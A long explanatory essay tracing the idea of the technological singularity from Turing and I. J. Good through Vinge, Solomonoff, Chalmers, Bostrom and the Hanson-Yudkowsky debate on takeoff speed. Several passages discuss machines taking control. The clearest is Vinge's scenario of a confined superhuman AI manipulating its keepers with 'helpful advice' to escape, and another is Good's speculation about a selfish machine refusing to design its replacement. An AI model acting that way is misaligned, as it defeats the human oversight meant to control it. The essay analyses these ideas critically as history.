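# The technological singularity: the idea of an intelligence explosion and the public warnings of 2014 and 2015

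## What the singularity means and where the idea came from, 1951 to 1993

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven change would be too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most versions of the prediction start from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do work for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem, holding a conversation or designing an engine. A machine that was better than people at all such work would also be better at building machines. Its successors might then improve so quickly that people could no longer understand or control the result. A handful of mathematicians developed this idea between 1951 and 1993, mostly in radio talks, lectures and short speculative papers. It reached a far larger public in 2014 and 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder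 Bill Gates spoke publicly about the dangers of superhuman AI.

### What the word means

Writers have used "singularity" to mean three different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The first is runaway growth in machine intelligence, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The British statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers notes that "singularity" is now a common name for it. The second is a horizon, a date beyond which nobody can make useful forecasts because the minds that drive events think in ways people cannot follow. The third is a steady acceleration of all technology, an idea that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made popular.

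The singularity could happen in one of these senses and not in another. Technology could speed up for another century without any machine designing its own successor. A runaway of machine intelligence could begin and then stall at a level people could still describe. Forecasts could fail because of a war, or because biologists had altered the human brain, without computers playing any part. The runaway sense itself involves several claims, and a reader may accept one and doubt the next. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, separated three: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow, and that the outcome would be disastrous if nobody controlled the process and enormously beneficial if somebody did.

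The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity stops behaving normally, often because it becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any given date. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), so the quantity would double infinitely many times within two years. No real machine can do that, so the practical question is how long a real process could follow such a curve before something slowed it down.

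Human-level AI can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's preferred term, means an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same, might lead from human-level AI to superintelligence. This passage is called the "takeoff". A fast takeoff takes days or months, and a slow one takes years or decades.

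### Turing's radio talks and von Neumann's remark

Alan Turing, the English mathematician who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, raised the prospect of machines overtaking people in two radio talks of about 1951. The BBC broadcast *Can digital computers think?* (1951) on its Third Programme on 15 May. Turing conceded that nobody yet knew how to programme a computer to behave like a brain, but said he was inclined to believe that someone would find out. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's accompanying warning that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people managed to keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing thought the human species would feel greatly humbled.

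Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." The machines would not die, and they could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. Intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand them. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control, and he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) for the idea. The novel describes a country whose people have destroyed their machinery for fear that it would supplant them.

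Turing's passages already contain two parts of the later idea, that machines would overtake humans quickly and that humans would lose control. His reasons differed from those of later writers. He pointed to machines that do not die and that learn from each other. In these passages he did not mention a machine that designs a better machine, the step that turns rapid improvement into a runaway process.

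The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* to his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician whose plan for a stored-program computer shaped most later machines. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, that progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

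This remark is weak evidence of early thinking about superintelligence, though later accounts often begin the history of the idea with it. Ulam wrote the single sentence down from memory after von Neumann's death, and it does not mention intelligent machines. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noting that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity. In the terms set out above, von Neumann described an acceleration that ends at a horizon, with no runaway. If he chose the phrase "essential singularity" with care, it fits that reading rather well. In mathematics, the term means a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite, so it suggests unpredictability more than unlimited growth.

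### I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion

Good supplied the missing mechanism. Born in London in 1916 to a family of Polish Jewish origin, he joined the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park in 1941. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* describes him as the main statistician there under Turing and then two others, and credits him with more than half the theory for using Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. For a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 he consulted for IBM. Part of his job was to assess the Perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of simple artificial neurons that would learn to recognise shapes from examples, without exact programming.

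On 17 December 1958 Good gave a lecture at IBM's research laboratory. IBM printed it in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns neurons, coding and the shortcomings of Rosenblatt's theorems, but one passage bears on self-improvement. Good defined learning as when an organisation with an aim changes its procedure, in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. He then defined "learning of type II", in which the organisation improves its method of improving, and so on. He applied this to the layers of the human cortex but did not connect it with the future of machines.

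Good discusses the future of machines in the last page or so. He wrote that once someone has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. He predicted that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The earliest full statement of the argument therefore included both the danger of extermination and the remedy of giving machines the right aim, before the technology had begun to work.

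Good thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came near a "critical size", a phrase that recalls a nuclear chain reaction. If so, there would be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones, a transition now called takeoff. He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because useful but weaker programs would lengthen the interval and give people time to adapt. He estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts its arrival between 1972 and 1988. The estimate assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

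Good returned to the subject in 1962 with "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby for many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton with a small further increase. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. A footnote defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that has ever happened in any science, and cites the IBM lecture and a page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* from 1951 for the idea.

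The chapter is partly a joke, and it is optimistic about politics. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he presumed the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to join together. The machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and their efficient robots would cause unemployment, but they could also suggest remedies. Good also considered whether a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

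Good's doubts are more interesting for the later debate. He wrote that machines might reach a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating and writing uninspired poetry. In that case, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling. In a note, he added that a brain above a certain size might have problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries do, though he found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more acceptable. An editorial comment at the end of the chapter also objected that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make headway. These are early forms of the argument from diminishing returns, which claims that each further improvement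 takes more effort than the one before.

The text that everyone quotes came three years later. According to an acknowledgement that the blog flyingpenguin reprints in *Good 1964*, Good based it on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of American engineers in January 1963. The argument of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fills a single paragraph and runs as follows:

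1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

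Steps 1 to 3 are sound, or very nearly. If people designed the first such machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can presumably design something better than itself. Step 4 is the problem, because an explosion requires each improvement to be about as large as the one before and to take no longer. Nothing in the definition ensures this, and Good's own 1962 note had suggested one way this might fail. His first step also requires more than the argument needs, since a machine that was superhuman at designing AI and mediocre at everything else could start the same process.

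Good answered one objection, from the physicist B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that the same engineers could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, but it rests on an assumption that is important to the debate, that the human level is not a natural stopping place and a machine that reached it would soon pass it.

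Quotations of the famous paragraph tend to leave out the condition about docility in step 5 and the paper's opening sentence, as the filmmaker James Barrat pointed out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. The condition is odd because people would depend on the machine itself to explain how to control it. The opening sentence reads, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wrote it during the Cold War, and Barrat takes him to have meant that humanity faced so many grave problems, including nuclear arms, that only better thinking could save it. Good thought people needed the machine in order to survive but did not yet know how to keep control of it.

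Good expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, the line of work that Rosenblatt had begun. Networks of artificial neurons did become the main method of AI. Good declined to guess about the machines after the first, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them. His remark connects the intelligence explosion to the idea of a horizon beyond which people cannot predict, because a forecaster cannot know what cleverer designers will build.

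Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 1978 or by 2000, the dates Good had forecast. In the paper, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he predicted that someone would more probably than not build one within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way." In Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he still expected the machine within a few decades. By then he was stressing its dangers as well as its promise, and he proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers.

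Near the end of his life, Good reversed his opening sentence about the survival of man. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, when he was in his early eighties, and he wrote a biographical note in the third person for the occasion. Nobody read it out, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who printed the relevant lines. In them, Good recalled the sentence and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared human beings to lemmings.

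Good had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years before he wrote the note, so it was a smaller change of mind than Barrat, our only source for it, suggests. In 1958 Good thought the outcome depended on the aims that people gave the machines, and by 1998 he no longer believed that rival nations would take care over those aims. His view of politics had changed, but he offered no new reason for thinking that an explosion would happen. Barrat also dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to the talks of 1962, about four years too late.

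### Vernor Vinge and the end of the human era

For some time Good's idea appeared mainly in fiction. Good himself had remarked in his 1965 paper that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Arthur C. Clarke used Good's name in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) to explain how the computer HAL 9000 had come to think. Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction about computers and networks, gave the intelligence explosion the name "singularity". He used the word for the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine in a one-page column for the magazine *Omni*, according to *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* on the site History of Information. The site dates the column to January 1993, but Vinge's own list of sources gives January 1983.

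The full statement came ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. Within thirty years, Vinge wrote, people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards the human era would end. He listed four ways in which this might happen:

- engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
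- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- the links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

All but the last of these depended largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his timetable on the steady progress of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for predicting, ever since the field began, that success would come within thirty years. To avoid a prediction whose date kept moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

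Vinge explained the runaway by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tries things out in the world and takes many generations. People can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with that of the lower animals. He called the result an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Exponential growth contains no singularity in the mathematical sense, but Vinge used the word for a limit to what we can predict, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he expected a runaway of intelligence to bring it about. He said the first to notice were science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and kept meeting an opaque wall across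 the future that was getting closer.

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot have minds, or single neurons might compute far more than most people supposed. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others conjectured that each neuron did so much that the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. If either objection held, Vinge expected growth in hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. There would be very powerful machines, and perhaps a golden age, but no machine would become conscious and progress would end.

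The most original part of the paper distinguishes a faster mind from a better one. Vinge called a mind of human quality that runs at high speed "weak superhumanity", and he used the idea to dispute the engineer Eric Drexler's claim that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He compared such a machine to a person locked in a house, with only a narrow channel of communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. A week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. In that time, Vinge said, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

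By "strong superhumanity," Vinge meant more than a human mind running faster. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in about nine hours, and the dog would still think like a dog. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the faster human, and that the stronger kind was a better guide to what would follow. The distinction weakens all confident forecasts, including his own. People can reason about a fast-thinking human prisoner because they know what human prisoners want, but they have very little basis for predicting a mind as far beyond theirs as theirs is beyond a dog's.

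Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible at all, no one could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else" gets there first, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He also thought competition would undermine attempts to build safety rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and rivals would favour the more dangerous model. Good reached the same conclusion about competition five years later, but neither man supported it with a historical case. Vinge's argument also depends on governments being unable to detect or punish a rival who broke an agreement. It gives a reason to expect that restraint will be hard, but does not show that it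 must fail.

Vinge thought the aftermath could be "pretty bad." The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, though he did not think it the most frightening. He asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. He wrote that a world of superhuman minds would still use minds of about human ability as components in larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might resemble people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of today in a mental hospital. Vinge complained that Good had foreseen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This complaint was somewhat unfair, because Good had mentioned extermination in his IBM lecture, although Vinge cited only the 1965 paper.

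Vinge had hoped to find a safer path in what he called intelligence amplification, which meant improving human beings through networks, interfaces and teams of people and computers. He thought it was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. But he ended up unsure that it was safer. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human nature, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might turn out to be kinder. In the best case he could imagine, human beings became their own successors and treated those who stayed behind well. Even that future seemed to him too strange to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that do not merge or copy themselves. He wrote that people could still choose the starting conditions, but that, as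 with starting an avalanche, it may not be clear beforehand which nudge is the right one.

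## The case that machine intelligence would grow explosively

Good gave no reason why each improvement in a machine should lead to another of the same size, but several later writers tried to give one. Their arguments range from an easily checked sum to a general formula for how fast an intelligent system improves, and all of them depend on how hard the next improvement is to find.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

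The simplest version of the argument concerns speed alone. Suppose that two years of research doubles the speed of computers, and that AI programs as able as human researchers take over the work. After two years, they move onto chips that are twice as fast and think twice as fast themselves, so the next two years' worth of research takes one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and the total comes to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. Ten doublings would make the programs 1,024 times faster and leave about a day and a half of the four years, and the eleventh doubling would have to happen in 17 hours.

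Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this "Solomonoff's law", after the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, but the figures come from a web essay that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected almost at once, in a message to the Extropians mailing list, that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that it would double with every two years of the machines' own working time. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback. He thought the scenario implausible, since nothing justified an endless run of doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities.

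The sum comes to four years only if every doubling requires two years of thought and the research consists entirely of thinking, which speeds up with the chips. But somebody also has to manufacture and test each chip. If that always took six months, no doubling could take less than six months, and growth would settle into an ordinary exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the general point that a quantity cannot grow to infinity in a finite time unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero.

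Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had built a more careful model eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. His machines do not think faster. They get cheaper, so the same budget buys more of them. He counted researchers, human and artificial together, in units of the existing community of computer scientists, and called that number *c*. If *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, then

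d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

In Solomonoff's model, spending adds researchers faster when computing is cheap, and computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. He chose the constant *A* so that a community of the existing size would halve the cost of computing every four years, and one of twice the size would halve it every two. The equations combine to give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because *c* is squared, it becomes infinite in a finite time at any positive rate of spending. If a year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes between four and five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

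He also estimated when this would happen. He guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps 10 million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, the same 10,000 machines would cost 100 million dollars in about 2025. Anyone who then spent 10 million dollars a year would reach the point of infinity about 11 years later.

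Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations are breaking down. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, which he compared to presenting mankind with relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. He acknowledged that the weak point was the assumption that costs would keep falling. They had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

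In 1985, Solomonoff had little evidence from existing programs that machines could improve themselves. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at an all-purpose reasoning program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff regarded a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a future milestone. He thought it would first require a general theory of problem solving, for which he allowed one to fifty years.

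In Yudkowsky's calculation the machine researchers become faster, and in Solomonoff's they become more numerous, but in neither do they become more intelligent. Solomonoff did add, in an afterthought, that one large machine might achieve far more than many separate ones, because its parts would share ideas in full detail, which people cannot do through speech. Hutter points out that if a whole society of simulated minds and its surroundings sped up together, nobody inside would notice any change, while people outside would soon be unable to follow what was going on. The stronger claim, that machines would also become more intelligent, needs a different argument.

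### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave that argument its most careful form. He wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which premise was false. His labels are AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Each line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", that is, barring such things as a disaster or a decision to stop:

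1. Somebody will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, choosing these cautious readings to make the premises easier to defend. He gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. But he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because he thought the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

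Chalmers supported premise 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine. If people can eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be at least as intelligent as the original. Searle would object that a simulated brain has no real understanding. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence by what a system does, since a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. He later relied on this argument less. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he discussed an objection from Carl Shulman and Bostrom. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, any beings who ask how easily it evolves will live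 on one of them, so its appearance on Earth does not show that it is easy to produce.

Premise 2 depends on there being what Chalmers called an extendible method of making intelligent systems, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot produce geniuses by getting better at it. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point making the simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Programming, artificial evolution and machine learning are extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or run the process for longer. To reject the premise, a critic must hold that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that people's ability to create intelligence happens to end exactly at their own level. Chalmers found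 neither very plausible. The premise has held up well, because machine learning, the method behind today's most capable systems, is one of those he listed as extendible.

Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers turned into a proof by induction. The proof starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator, by an amount δ. If that machine and each of its successors can create a machine more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence must eventually pass any level of intelligence, including superintelligence. Each step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

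Whether an explosion follows depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, a hundred generations multiply capability nearly 14,000 times. In Chalmers's example, the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. Even an endless line of machines would then never get more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. There would be no explosion, even though every machine would be better than its creator, as Good said it would be.

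Chalmers thought returns were more likely to grow than to shrink. His evidence was that small differences in ability among people seem to produce very large differences in what they design. In his example, Turing produced the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but it shows only that a somewhat better designer can produce a far better product, and the thesis requires that product to be a better designer itself. The example also credits Turing alone with a machine that owed a great deal to other people's mathematics and engineering.

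His fallback argument was that even if improvements in quality ran out soon after the human level, machines could still gain in speed and numbers. In his reply, he imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years. He thought such a being would be well above people, though the gap might be closer to that between a human and a dog than to that between a human and a mouse.

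Some critics doubt that "intelligence" names any single quantity. Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't depend on there being one. It requires only an ability such that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming skill might be the first ability and scientific reasoning the second. This version is less vulnerable to the critics' objection, but its conclusion is narrower, because programming skill could grow explosively while the ability to make peace or judge wisely stayed about the same.

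In the phrase "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a shortage of energy, a law against the research, or a lack of interest in creating a successor. A ceiling on intelligence would not count, because then the ability would be missing. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motives. People might decide not to go on, or the machines might see that a successor was not in their interest. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such machines, since a foreign power would then probably build them first.

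By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly and about seven rejected it wholeheartedly. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest to the weak point in the argument, objecting that a series of ever-smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each step has to be at least δ. This is logically correct, but it leaves open why machines should keep making steps of that size. Chalmers accepted that this was the key issue and said that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

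A teacher in one of his audiences, at Berkeley, offered the neatest test of the thesis. Suppose people taught someone to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, this superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can do. AI differs in that its designers can change the machine's "brain" as well as its lessons. But the parody shows that Good's wording alone cannot establish an intelligence explosion, since the same wording would also establish a teaching explosion.

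### Bostrom on effort and recalcitrance

Chalmers left the speed of the process open, beyond saying "within decades". Bostrom had been writing about timing since *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed a formula for the takeoff itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critical reply to the book, writes it as

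d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort put into improving it, which Bostrom called optimization power, and *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. The system improves twice as fast if the effort doubles, and half as fast if the remaining problems become twice as hard.

The interesting cases are those in which the system does some of the work on itself, so that effort grows with intelligence. What happens then depends on recalcitrance:

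| Effort | Recalcitrance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, all from human engineers | Constant | The same gain every year |
| Grows in proportion to intelligence | Constant | Exponential growth |
| Grows in proportion to intelligence | Grows in proportion to intelligence | The same gain every year |
| Grows in proportion to intelligence | Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | Infinite intelligence in a finite time |

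Benthall analyzed the cases in which intelligence drives effort while recalcitrance either stays constant or rises. He showed that self-improvement produces no explosion if recalcitrance rises as fast as effort. This might happen if a system made the easy discoveries first and then had to search longer for each new one.

Bostrom expected machine intelligence to grow quickly, at least around the human level. He thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than a fast one, over in minutes, hours or days, or a moderate one of months or years. One reason was a crossover point, after which the system would contribute more to its own improvement than its engineers and the rest of the world did. Each gain would then increase the effort behind the next. He also saw several ways in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, could be low at this stage. A project might lack only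 one component, so that a single insight took it from well below the human level to well above it. Enough hardware might already exist to run the successful program on far more machines. A program that had learned to read with understanding could quickly absorb much of what people have written. He also argued that people exaggerate the distance between a dull human and a brilliant one because they rarely compare other kinds of minds. On a wider scale the two are close together, so an improving machine might pass quickly from one to the other.

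These are good reasons to think that a machine could move quickly through the human range, but weaker reasons to think that it would keep going. A system can use up spare hardware and unread books only once, and then it has to find improvements elsewhere. The formula does not settle the matter, because nobody can put numbers into it. As Benthall noted, Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Even exponential growth may not be an explosion in any useful sense. A machine that doubled its ability every ten years would fit the exponential row of the table, but people would have plenty of time to get used to it.

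### One machine or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated much the same question at length six years earlier, with more attention to where the growth would take place. They held the debate on their shared blog in November and December 2008 and published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" imitates the sound of an explosion and became a nickname for a sudden takeoff. By then Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His central idea was a "seed AI", a program that begins below the human level in most respects but understands its own design well enough to improve it. Chalmers also allowed that a self-improving system could, in principle, start from far below the human level.

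Yudkowsky's main argument was about feedback. In the past, he wrote, whatever made the improvements stayed roughly the same while it worked on something else. Natural selection improved brains, and brains of a constant design improved technology. A seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares this difference to the one between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. He argued that such a self-improving process should either "peter out" as improvements stop leading to further ones, or race ahead. Growth at a pace that people would find comfortable requires a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely to exist.

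Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) used the chip-maker Intel to show why ordinary technology does not already grow explosively. If Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, but none of the knowledge that went into them, they would design chips somewhat faster, but nowhere near ten times faster, because most of the work is human thinking, which would be no faster than before. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, faster chips would speed up their thinking too.

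He had other reasons to expect a jump. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more, which suggested to him that general intelligence might work like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough ago for evolution to have made many changes. He also thought that hardware had far outpaced anyone's understanding of how to use it for thinking, so the first correct design might start with an enormous surplus of speed. Finally, he thought people were poor programmers by nature, and compared a person writing code to someone with no visual cortex who can paint only one dot at a time.

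A reader objected that Yudkowsky could hardly call a six-month takeoff unlikely when he admitted that he could not calculate its course. Yudkowsky replied that it is hard to predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go, but much easier to estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He considered growth at a human pace a similarly small target. His reply works only if slow outcomes make up a small share of the possible ones, and he had no way of measuring that share. His argument from feedback is therefore a reason to take sudden growth seriously, but it does not show how likely such growth is.

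Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop tools that help improve one another, to keep the improvements secret, and to reveal itself only when it is efficient enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of success. He then compared UberTool with a real project. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience of computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of his century and understood its potential unusually well, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small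 insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not do enough to improve the process that made them. A computer mouse helps an engineer but does not change the engineer's brain. The reply is fair. Engelbart's failure is evidence that a small team with better tools does not take over the world, but it is only weak evidence about a system that can redesign its own mind.

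Hanson drew his broader evidence from the history of growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he wrote that many dozens of new factors had come and gone over the past few million years, but overall growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributed all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and noted that each had spread its gains more equally than the last. He regarded an AI's ability to change its own design as one more new factor, and saw no special reason why it should let "a small project machine in a basement" overtake everybody else in a weekend. Until there was real self-improvement to study, he preferred to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on growing economies. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning "reference class tennis", because each side can pick the past events that suit it, and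 he wanted to discuss how the mechanism would work instead.

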